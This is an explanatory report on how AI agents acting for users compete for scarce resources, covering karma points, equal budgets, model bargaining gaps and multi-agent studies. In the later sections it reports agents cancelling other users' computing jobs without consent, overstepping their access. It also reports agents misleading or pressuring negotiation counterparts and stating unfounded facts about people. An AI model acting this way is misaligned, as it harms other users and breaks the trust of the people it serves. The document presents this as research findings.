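Tomašev and colleagues take the idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up a desert island. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells, and they bid for everything on the island until nobody would rather have someone else's goods than their own. Dworkin called this the envy test. In their version, no user should prefer another's resources and unspent currency to their own. The test protects people better here than in an auction between rich and poor, because every user had enough currency to buy what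 any other user got.

Equal budgets achieve little when there is only one thing to buy. If two agents each have 100 units and both users want only the same hotel room, both agents bid 100 and a coin toss decides. Tomašev and colleagues imagine one user who cares most about being near the beach and another who wants good public transport. With two suitable hotels, each agent can bid for the one its user prefers, and both users do better than they would in a lottery. A budget that agents can spend on many resources over many weeks can use both the differences in what people want, which Dworkin's auction relies on, and the differences in when they want the same thing, which karma relies on.

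Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents might get more out of the same budget. They also say the auction would need additional mechanisms for people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them, because it accounts only for participants.

### People whose needs are always high

Karma does not give more turns to people who are more often in a hurry. In one simulation by Elokda and colleagues, most users were urgent 10% of the time, and one user in ten was urgent half the time. The frequently urgent users won only 43.6% of their contests, while the others won 50.7%. An all-knowing controller would have let the frequently urgent users win 68%.

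The same feature means that users gain nothing by exaggerating their urgency. A user who treats every trip as an emergency runs out of points, whether the emergencies are real or not. In the 2025 paper, Elokda and colleagues prove that when users compete for a single resource and the system reaches equilibrium, each user gets a fixed share of the resource in the long run. These shares are equal unless the designer gives some users more of the redistributed points.

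They defend this by arguing that a system should not compare urgency between people. In their example, 9,000 commuters compete for fast lanes that can carry a fifth of the traffic. The benefit of a faster trip depends on urgency, which averages 2 for each commuter. Some commuters always have an urgency of 2, while others have 9 on one day in eight and 1 on the rest. A controller that always served the most urgent commuters would never let the first group in. It would also reward anyone who overstated their urgency.

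Elokda and colleagues prefer to maximise what economists call Nash welfare. This means multiplying together everyone's gains over having no priority system at all:

(gain of user 1) × (gain of user 2) × … × (gain of user n)

If anyone gains nothing, the product of everyone's gains is zero, so the rule leaves nobody out. Doubling all of one person's reported gains doubles the product for every allocation, so it doesn't change which allocation is best. In the example, commuters whose urgency is constant get fewer places at the most popular times and more at other times. Commuters whose trips are rarely urgent give up most of their other places so that they can travel at the most popular times when a trip is urgent. Elokda and colleagues prove that karma can produce this outcome under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that priority is so scarce that people get it only at their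 own most urgent times.

This is a reasonable way to treat two commuters who differ in how well they plan their mornings. It is much less reasonable for someone who needs dialysis three times a week, because that patient's bids would look the same as those of a person who is always late.

A designer could give the patient a larger share of the redistributed points. With a single resource, a double share would give the patient roughly twice as much priority in the long run, as long as most other users kept a single share. Somebody would have to check the patient's condition once, rather than before every trip. Feeding America similarly gives more shares to food banks that serve more people.

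Dworkin recognised that giving every survivor the same number of clamshells to bid with would be unfair to those with disabilities. He proposed compensating them with the amount of insurance cover that people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk of disability. Members of a karma system could apply the same test by asking how many extra points they would set aside for dialysis patients if they didn't know which of them would need dialysis.

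If the operator shares points equally among all members, people who use the system often are at a disadvantage. A commuter who passes 40 crossings a day gets as many points as a neighbour who passes two, but has 20 times as many contests to spend them on. Giving points directly to the driver who yields would avoid this, because the points users receive would rise with the number of contests. But that version works less well when users are short-sighted.

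### Newcomers and one-off encounters

If a new account starts with 10 points, a user can spend them, close the account and open another. If it starts with none, someone who has just moved to the city may lose every contest in their first week, even on the way to hospital. A compromise would be to start newcomers at zero but give them a full share of each redistribution. At 2 points a day, they could save 10 points in five days by not bidding.

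Visitors are harder to accommodate because they have no reason to save karma. A tourist on the last day of a trip does best by bidding all of it, even for a trivial errand. Karma works only if users expect to compete for priority again, though not necessarily against the same people.

Karma therefore suits a daily commute much better than a hospital operation that most people need once in their lives. A patient could use points saved from years of yielding at crossings, but then people who drove a lot would get earlier operations. Checking medical need directly would make more sense.

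### Cash payments and duplicate accounts

A rule against selling points doesn't stop users from taking money to let someone else go first. Suppose A is in a hurry and is about to bid 4 points. B's agent offers A's agent 15 cents to bid nothing. As with tradable credits, the 15 cents does A more good than going first would, so A accepts. B wins with a bid of 1 point instead of 5.

A and B both gain, but who goes first again depends on money. Other users lose, because they share 1 point instead of 5 and B keeps 4 points to use against someone else. Tradable credits at least make such sales visible to the regulator. An operator could make deals harder by hiding who is competing until all the bids are in, as the experiment did. Hiding competitors could work for computing jobs, but cars at a crossing can detect one another.

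The currency that Tomašev and colleagues propose raises the same problem more directly. They suggest that people might be able to exchange it for ordinary money, with some human oversight. If users could buy it freely, richer users could add to the equal budgets that everyone starts with.

Duplicate accounts are useful even if nobody can transfer points between them. A person with ten accounts gets ten starting balances and ten shares of every redistribution, and can bid from whichever account has the most points. To avoid recruiting anyone twice, the karma experiment accepted only one participant from each small block of internet addresses.

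A public system would need stronger checks than internet addresses, since a household can share one and one person can use several. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agent markets to need credentials, registration and monitoring. Tying accounts to verified people raises the same privacy problem as keeping records of money bids, unless the operator stores identities separately from bids.

### Who decides what the points can buy?

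Without money, the operator must make decisions that a price would otherwise settle: who can join, how many points each member receives and which queues accept them. At Google, administrators favour the teams they think contribute most to the business. A city would need a different basis for allocating points, and residents could reasonably disagree about whether delivery vans or visitors should get the same allowance as they do.

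Elokda and colleagues consider whether one pool of points should cover several services, such as road space, electricity and internet capacity. They prove that, with two resources, every user does at least as well with a shared pool as with separate ones, provided the shared system has an equilibrium. This is because each user can still take their usual share of both resources, or give up some of one for more of the other. Someone who works from home, for example, could spend fewer points on the fast lane and use them to charge an electric car at a busier time.

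The proof assumes that users choose what is good for them. Elokda and colleagues give the example of people in poorer communities who accept colder homes in exchange for faster journeys and later suffer worse health. Points would not prevent this, because a person with a long commute and a badly insulated home needs more heating and fast travel than an equal budget of points can cover. Separate pools of points for heating and travel would protect that person's heating but leave them with a slower journey.

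## Is an equal budget enough if some agents bargain better?

An equal budget is not enough when agents bargain or race for priority, because a better or faster agent gets more out of the same money or points. It comes closer when the rules are so simple that a cheap agent can follow them as well as an expensive one.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Suppose a booking system gives every user 100 points a month, much like the equal agent currency that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Wealth can still affect who gets the good slots. Dan has no agent, so he misses most short-notice openings and his points go unspent. Eva's basic agent spends 12 points on slots that a better agent would get for 8. Farid runs ten agents, and each asks for a slot the moment it opens.

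Sharp and colleagues identify three dimensions of agentic inequality: availability, quality and quantity. An agent is available to a user only if it is on sale, they can afford it and it works in a language they speak. It also needs access to the service the user wants to use. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how websites often block a customer's agent as if it were a malicious bot, sometimes in secret. If a booking site admitted only its own premium agent, a free agent would be useless there, however capable it was.

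The parts of an agent's quality do not necessarily improve together. Good reasoning may become cheap while access to live data or a private booking database stays expensive.

The value of extra agents depends on the task. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which larger groups of agents did better on hard problems, but copies of one agent soon repeat each other's work. In a queue, repetition still helps, because each identical request is another chance to be first.

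People with few alternatives are also likely to depend more on their agents. If Eva's agent fails on the morning she needs a hospital appointment, she may have nobody else to book it, while a wealthier user can ask a human assistant.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal comes close to a real test of equal budgets with unequal agents. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting them.

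Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after they had finished a survey about the results.

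| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | About 2 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference, so chance could easily explain the gap in satisfaction. The price gaps are better established, and each is about a fifth of the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when the seller's agent ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the estimates cover only completed deals and may overstate the effect if Opus agents were also better at finding promising trades.

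Gaps of this size could quickly make equal budgets unequal. Suppose two users start with 100 points each and bargain over turns that usually sell for 10. Over a month, each buys ten turns from the other. If their agents bargain equally well, both users finish with 100 points. If one agent sells turns for 12 points and buys them for 8, its user earns 120, spends 80 and finishes with 140, while the other user finishes with 60.

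People in Project Deal did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

A weak agent would be even harder to notice in a market for priority. Participants in Project Deal could see a list of what they had bought and sold, but a passenger who waits at a crossing never learns whether a better agent would have got them through. So an operator couldn't rely on complaints to reveal the problem.

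Users could not make up for a weak model by giving it tougher instructions. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively got higher prices as sellers, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect from the instructions.

The participants were a small, self-selected group of employees at an AI company, and some wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. They also traded goods instead of priority. A seller who turns down a low offer for a bike can wait for another buyer, but a turn at a crossing is worthless a few seconds later. That leaves less time for clever bargaining and makes a quick reply more valuable.

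### Bargaining between unequal models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over real products, from electronics to property. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The baseline was a set of deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators they tested. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline when they bought from R1, and received 7% to 14% less when they sold to it. The average payment in the baseline was over $1.4 million, so expensive property probably accounts for most of these differences.

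Sellers' larger losses matter where drivers pay each other for turns, because the driver who waits is the seller. The cleaner who yields at 40 crossings a day could lose part of her compensation to drivers whose agents bargain better. But in Project Deal, buyers with a weak model lost about as much as sellers with one, so sellers may not always lose more.

Weak models also agreed to deals above their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the users at risk were those with the least to spend. A large budget can also be a disadvantage if the agent handles it badly. Some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend, and then accepted a price above retail.

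Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer's agent had private information about demand, and the agents had to agree on a quantity and a payment. With the least capable models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the companies' flagship models. More capable models also created more value for the two sides to share, achieving 98.9% of the possible total compared with 91.0% for the weakest group.

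Capability was a less reliable guide to a model's share. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the smaller GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But among flagship models from different companies, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% of the value as the seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. A user could pay for a top model and still get a poor deal because of its bargaining style.

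In Liang and Xu's experiment, the setting that mattered most was free. They told each agent how heavily to discount a deal for every extra round it took. Both agents could see these figures, which explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides divided the value. If agents in a real market respond the same way, people who know how to configure an agent could gain an advantage over people who keep the default settings.

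In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found another limit to a clever agent's advantage. When they told agents what the other side valued, the agents understood this but did not reliably use it to get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final terms.

Opening offers may have mattered in Project Deal as well. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. If much of a strong model's advantage comes from its opening offers, a cheap agent could gain some of that advantage by following a simple rule for its first offer.

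### Paying for a faster agent

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, whose own agents replied with offers. The customers' agents were told to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. Yet all the models strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying quickly over making a better offer at 10 to 30 times.

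Suppose two agents ask a third to give up a hotel room. If the third agent behaves like those in the simulation, it will probably sell to whichever asks first, even if the slower one would have paid more. An equal budget does little for a user whose agent never gets to make an offer. The simulation used 2025 models and invented businesses, so newer agents may be more likely to compare offers. An operator can remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a fixed time before choosing one, as Vasirani and Ossowski's crossing auction does by collecting them for one second.

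Where replying first does matter, people can already pay for a faster agent. AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Its fast mode works up to 2.5 times as quickly and costs twice as much, $16 and $80, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that this mode runs the same model with no change in its intelligence, so the extra money buys only speed.

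OpenAI's equivalent is also called Fast mode, though it was called Priority processing until July 30, 2026. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises faster and more consistent responses "even during peak demand". The price for GPT-6.2 Astra is $16 per million tokens read and $80 per million written. Customers can choose Fast mode for each request. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly while the service is under strain, OpenAI may process some requests at the standard speed and price, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*. OpenAI also offers a separate tier, Ultrafast, for two of its models.

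Patient customers can pay less. Discourse's *Service tiers on Open AI providers* (2026) lists GPT-5.4's March prices per million input tokens as $1.25 for slower, less reliable service, $2.50 for standard service and $5 for priority. Priority customers can slow everyone else down if the provider doesn't add enough computers to serve them.

These charges are small beside the price of a hotel room. With Claude Fable 5.2, an agent that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 while negotiating a booking would cost 24 cents at standard speed and 48 cents in fast mode. Ten fast agents would cost $4.80. But users pay these charges with their own money, so wealthier users gain an advantage that an equal allowance of points does not limit.

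At a crossing, a 24-cent negotiation would cost more than the 20 cents B would pay for the turn, so an agent there would have to use a much cheaper model or a simple program. The same number of tokens costs about 0.6 cents with GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheapest models OpenAI lists for Fast mode.

Speed has also become cheaper. Anthropic charged up to six times the standard price for fast mode when it introduced the feature for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. It charges double for Fable 5.2. But a lower price helps poorer users keep up only if richer users don't switch to something even faster.

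### Could cheap agents make things fairer?

Wealthy people already have lawyers, brokers and personal assistants to act for them. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people similar help by comparing prices, challenging unfair charges and dealing with paperwork. Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, expects AI to help customers against companies that profit from their confusion or fatigue. One of his examples is a newspaper subscription that a reader could start online but cancel only by phone.

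This argument is strong when one person's success takes nothing from anyone else. If the cleaner's agent fills in the form for a half-price toll, she gets the discount no matter what agents other drivers have. Cheap agents would also help people who now compete with software by hand. Someone who refreshes a booking page has far more to gain from a first agent than a wealthy user has from a slightly better one.

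The argument is weaker when everyone wants the same place, because the result depends on how a user's agent compares with its rivals. If everyone has a free agent that replies in two seconds, a paid agent that replies in one still claims the place first. Free agents might even leave some people worse off, if they bring in more people competing for the same number of places.

Early studies of AI at work found that it often helped less experienced staff the most. Sharp and colleagues think this pattern may not continue, because those workers used AI as a tool rather than handing whole tasks over to it. They expect most people to have basic agents, but they also expect inequality to persist in the most valuable uses.

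How much this matters depends on what the agent has to do. In Liang and Xu's study, mid-range models avoided loss-making contracts almost as well as flagship models, so paying more would have added little protection. But in a race to reply first, even a fast agent loses if a rival has a faster one.

### A guaranteed agent

Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. They compare this to what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, things people need whatever they want to do with their lives. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones, but a single public provider could weaken competition and make it hard for people to switch.

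The guarantee would set a minimum without limiting what other people could buy. It would help Dan, who has no agent, more than Eva, who already has a basic one. In a bargaining system, Eva would still lose points to users with better agents.

Somebody would have to check that the guaranteed agent was good enough, since Project Deal suggests that users may not be able to tell. Sharp and colleagues propose comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks. An operator could publish the average number of points each kind of agent spent on similar slots.

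Ordinary software can provide some protection, even for a user with a weak agent, by rejecting any payment above the user's limit. This would have stopped the overspending that Zhu and colleagues observed. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using less capable models automatically check that a contract is profitable. These checks prevent the worst deals, but they would let Eva's agent keep paying 12 points for an 8-point slot.

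### Matching agents of similar ability

Another remedy is to match agents so they bargain only with others of similar ability. Pattison and colleagues mention proposals to do this by giving agents credentials, though they don't expect an easy solution. Matching could work in a market like Project Deal, where each agent has many possible trading partners, but it would not work for two cars at a crossing, because neither can choose who else arrives.

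Ability is also hard to rank. Qwen's flagship was highly capable but did badly when selling to other companies' models, so a single score could put it in the wrong group. When two weak agents bargain with each other, both users may lose. In Liang and Xu's study, almost all the loss-making contracts came from the least capable models.

If all the users wanted the same limited places, the operator would have to reserve some for each group. Otherwise the stronger agents could take most of the places before the weaker ones had finished negotiating. But a wealthy user would then have a reason to enter a cheap agent in the weaker group as well as a premium agent in the stronger one.

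### Why a truthful auction is only half a solution

Simple rules can remove most of the advantage of skill without anyone testing or sorting the agents. Suppose A has the right to go first at a crossing, and the turn is worth 12 cents to A and 20 to B. If their agents bargain, any price between 12 and 20 cents leaves both users better off, and the more skilled agent gets more of the 8-cent difference. In a second-price auction, A's agent bids 12, B's bids 20, and B pays A's bid of 12, so the agents have nothing to negotiate.

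A better model could not improve this result for A, because an honest bid is already the best one. A faster agent would not help either, as long as both bids arrived before the deadline. Extra agents would not help, because a second bid from the same user either changes nothing or raises the price that user pays. A good agent would still estimate more accurately what the turn was worth to its user, but it could not exploit a weaker rival.

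Although waiting harms A three times as much as it harms B, B still goes first because B earns five times as much, and better software for A cannot change the order.

Giving A and B equal points instead of money removes B's advantage but makes skill important again. A's agent can judge what 12 cents is worth because A can spend the money on other things. Points are useful only for getting future turns, so the agent has to predict how often A will be in a hurry and how many points other users will bid. Graduate students from a game theory class did much better than the online participants in the karma experiment because they had that kind of skill.

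A second-price rule would not remove this problem. It lets an agent safely bid what a turn is worth, but the agent still has to work out how many points that is. Timeboost used second-price auctions, and three companies still won almost all of them, probably in part because they predicted prices better.

An operator could instead make the same predictions for everyone. In Google's market for AI chips, teams rank their jobs and a shared program places the bids. In a similar booking system, each user's agent could report how urgent a request was, and one program would decide how many of that user's points to bid. A user who always claimed to be in a hurry would still run out of points. An expensive agent could then help mainly by understanding its user's needs better.

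Users would have to trust that program with their points. Pattison and colleagues worry about agents that serve the platform instead of the user. A booking site, for example, might be tempted to bid better for its most profitable customers. Outside auditors could test for this by submitting identical requests from different accounts and comparing the bids.

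## How do agents behave when their users compete for one resource?

When several users share a resource through separate agents, the group often does worse than it would if one agent served everyone. The agents miss each other's messages, leave capacity unused and, with some models, shut down other users' work. No known study has varied users' wealth while their agents competed for priority, so how rich and poor users would fare is still untested.

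### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings: an overnight computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. It compared a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has their own agent. No agent could bid, so teams had to settle priority by talking or by acting first.

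In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers want jobs finished by morning but together need more tokens than their budget allows. In one scenario, four researchers need 288 million tokens and have 100 million. Nadia's results will inform a launch decision on Monday, while Rosa says Friday would be fine for hers. All the jobs start automatically, so if the agents do nothing, Rosa's job uses up tokens that Nadia needs. The agents can judge a job's importance only from what its user says about deadlines and consequences.

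The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best result the budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator averaged 64% and the teams 30%. Teams whose agents could not send messages scored 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

In the larger teams, most agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. Low scores also correlated with starting late and, especially, with using tokens on jobs that never finished.

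The software teams had a similar problem with priorities. Four users each wanted a fix included before a release deadline, but they shared one or two test machines. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the value of the best plan, compared with 92% for the coordinator. Of any two fixes a team completed, the more valuable one came first at most 49% of the time, no better than in a random order, compared with at least 97% for coordinators.

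### Even shares and other people's jobs

To measure how evenly users fared, Paliskara and colleagues used the Jain index:

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²))

where each x is one user's result and n is the number of users. The index is 1 when everyone does equally well and 1/n when one person gets everything, which is 0.25 for four users. If four users get 80%, 40%, 40% and 0% of what they wanted, it is 160² / (4 × 9,600), or about 0.67.

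Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. But an even result is not necessarily a good one, since four users who each get 10% of what they wanted would score 1 on the index. The index also doesn't account for need. Giving Rosa as much as Nadia would raise the score, even though Rosa said she could wait.

The models differed more sharply in how they treated other users' jobs. The computing system let any agent cancel any job. Agents in GPT and Qwen teams cancelled other users' jobs or cut them to zero workers 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, without getting consent or telling the owner's agent. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

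Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. An operator that looked only at the total value of finished work might therefore prefer agents that shut down other people's jobs.

### Moving someone else's appointment

In the clinic scenarios, 17 to 52 callers each have their own agent, and the day's calendar is full. The clinic's rules put medical need first, so an agent may move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient. The agent succeeds only if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one.

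One patient, Dennis, takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that can interact with it, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the easier version, he explains all this when he calls. In the harder version, he only asks to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to another agent while calling about her inhaler.

The table shows the percentage of urgent cases that succeeded.

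| Model | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts in one call | Team, facts spread out | Coordinator, facts spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

When the models received the facts in one call, the gap was small for three of them. The gap may also look larger than it would in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers screened the scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle them.

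Missing information explains only part of the teams' failures. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were spread out, at least one agent knew all the facts by the end. Opus 5 agents mostly booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

More communication did not always help. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time when their agents could not message each other, compared with 69.5% when they could. Agents that could not message each other could still use the shared calendar and patient notes.

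A rule that puts need first depends on agents being willing to displace people who booked early. If agents are reluctant to do this, those people keep their places, and the system moves back towards first come, first served.

### An offer to pay more than an even share

In the group orders and bookings, one user makes a request that affects the others, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an even share. Suppose four travellers book a house for $400, and one offers to pay $160 so that the others pay $80 each. Another traveller's agent might change everyone's share back to $100, or confirm the booking before reading the offer.

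Across all 25 scenarios of this kind, Opus 5 coordinators honoured the request 88% of the time and Opus 5 teams 44%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. For almost every completed order or booking, someone had sent the request to the confirming agent. But messages arrived only between an agent's turns, and the request reached that agent in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

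Agents also made changes that went against the request in 65% to 77% of team runs. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, at least one agent stated something about a person as fact with no basis in anything it had been told or had read. These statements may have been mistakes, and the researchers did not establish that they caused the failures. But where priority depends on what agents say about their users' needs, a single false statement could put the wrong person first.

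The offer to pay extra is the closest these scenarios come to unequal wealth. The user pays more to help the others and gets nothing in return, so the offer is unlike a bid.

### What closed the gap?

Different settings needed different remedies. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. Every version of the lead improved the Claude teams' scores, even one that could only give advice. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers warned the lead against equal shares but told the coordinator only "Do your best for everyone."

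In the hardest software scenario, adding a lead agent without guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. The score rose to 95% when the researchers gave all the agents a priority order and had the lead drop the lowest-ranked fix at the start. Opus 5 agents given the order did just as well without a lead. Each of these results comes from only five runs.

In the clinic, three instructions were enough:

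- Do not send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller.
- Book the appointment before ending the call.

The instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both teams then outperformed their coordinators, which had not received the instructions.

Letting only a lead confirm group orders and bookings made almost no difference. Blocking confirmation until the agent had read its messages worked much better. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, the team honoured the request in 73% of cases with this block and 46% without it.

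A lead can put the most important work first only if it can identify that work. The researchers had assigned a value to every job, and users' messages contained strong hints about the order. But in a public queue, people would disagree about the ranking, and ranking jobs by willingness to pay would again favor wealthier users.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents can also waste a resource by all choosing the same option. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to finish it. One server could take six jobs and the other could take two. The larger server had just recovered from a failure, and every agent saw a record showing that it worked.

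Eight jobs could have finished, but agents running on four of the five models sent almost every job to the larger server, so only about six finished and the smaller server stood idle. This was a poor choice even for a selfish agent. If the other eight agents choose the larger server, an agent that joins them has a two-in-three chance of finishing its job, while on the smaller server it is certain to finish. Agents on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished only 4.9 jobs on average.

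If each agent had chosen the larger server at random 74% of the time, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished. Telling agents on two of the models how many others were competing did not solve the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, without explaining what it was for, raised the average from 6.0 jobs to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. When all nine agents saw the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.1. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose the larger server whatever numbers they saw.

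Booking agents that run on the same model could all try to book the same clinic while another had free appointments. An auction for that clinic's appointments would then make people pay for a shortage that their own agents had created.

### Bidding for a share

Some resources, such as network capacity, can be divided among everyone who bids. In a proportional-share auction, each user gets

share = own bid / total of all bids

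and pays their bid. A richer user can buy a larger share, but nobody who bids is shut out completely.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested such an auction in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. Suppose two users each value the whole resource at $2. If both agents think only of the current round, each bids 50 cents. Each user gets half, worth $1, and gains 50 cents. If both agents bid 10 cents instead, each user still gets half but gains 90 cents.

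When the researchers told agents to maximise their gain in the current round, the bids settled at the selfish level. In a ten-round version, the bids fell and the users gained more. But the researchers had explained the benefit of low bids in the prompt and told agents to match a low bid and punish a high one, so this is weak evidence that agents would collude unprompted. The seller also loses what the users save, and in the example revenue falls from $1 to 20 cents.

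The agents often appealed to fairness in their reasoning, but they tended to assume that the other user valued the resource as much as their own user did. When the two users valued it very differently, the agents switched abruptly from cooperating to playing selfishly. If agents respond to income gaps in the same way, they might cooperate least when their users are most unequal. However, the experiments varied how much each user valued the resource, not how much money each user had.

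### When one agent has more to spend

Language models may make auction outcomes slightly more unequal even when bidders have equal budgets. *BLAST* (2026) compares language models with simple bidding programs in simulated auctions for radio spectrum. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same, was about 0.16 to 0.17 with language models and 0.13 to 0.14 with the simple programs.

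*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest known test of unequal wealth. Five agents, each with its own programming task and deadline, bid credits for turns on one shared machine. They could send private messages before voting on the order of turns, and their instructions made bids the main consideration. In one version, one agent started with 500 more credits than the others.

With GLM-5.3, the richer agent went first in 45% of the rounds it entered while it had more than two-thirds of its credits left, but in only 11% once it had less than a third left. Overall, it went first in 34%, compared with the 20% expected if five equal agents entered every round. With some other models, its advantage did not fade like this. A wealthy person with a monthly income would not run out of money in the same way.

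Kumar and colleagues varied deadlines in a separate test. During the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadline bid an average of 101 credits, while agents with more time bid 46. By the third task, the urgent agents were bidding 70 and the others were bidding 225. The researchers think the urgent agents had learned to stop spending credits on turns that came too late to be useful. A low bid can therefore mean either that a user has little need or that it is too late to meet a great need.

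Agents on newer models also agreed to take turns, and sometimes kept their word when they would have gained by breaking it. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." A few coalitions excluded other agents with similar claims. Agents on the cheaper models formed no coalitions, so their users, who may already be at a disadvantage in bargaining, could lose out further if better agents made deals among themselves.

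### The missing experiment

SCARCE gave one agent more credits, but nobody had to give up anything else to pay for a turn. It also tested budgets and deadlines separately, so it cannot show whether a rich user with a trivial task would beat a poor user with an urgent one.

An experiment could test this with two users like A and B, one earning $20 an hour and the other $100. Waiting would harm each user by either 2 or 6 units. The researchers would run all four combinations, then repeat each run with the incomes swapped and everything else unchanged. Income would have decided the order only where the swap changed who went first.

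An experiment should first run all the agents on the same model, so that differences in skill do not affect the result. It could then compare a money auction, equal points, a lottery and a single coordinator, and measure separately how much waiting harms rich and poor users. In theory, B, the richer user, would win the auction for a trivial errand even if A had an urgent trip, but language models might not bid this way. B's agent might bid less if it knew A's situation, so the experiment should also vary what agents know about each other's users.

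A test of agents competing for one resource should include both users who answer their agents' questions and users who do not. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 11,200 negotiations, a simulated user's participation raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. It also roughly doubled the rate at which agents misled or wrongly pressured the other side. When the user sent only neutral replies, the payout did not rise, but the misconduct persisted. A manager at a desk can answer an agent's questions more easily than a cleaner mid-shift, so having time to supervise an agent could become another advantage.

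An experiment with simulated users would show whether agents turn income into priority, but the researchers would have to make up the users' needs. To find out whether bids reflect real needs, they would have to recruit people with different incomes, let agents spend the participants' own money, and ask the participants afterwards how waiting had affected them.

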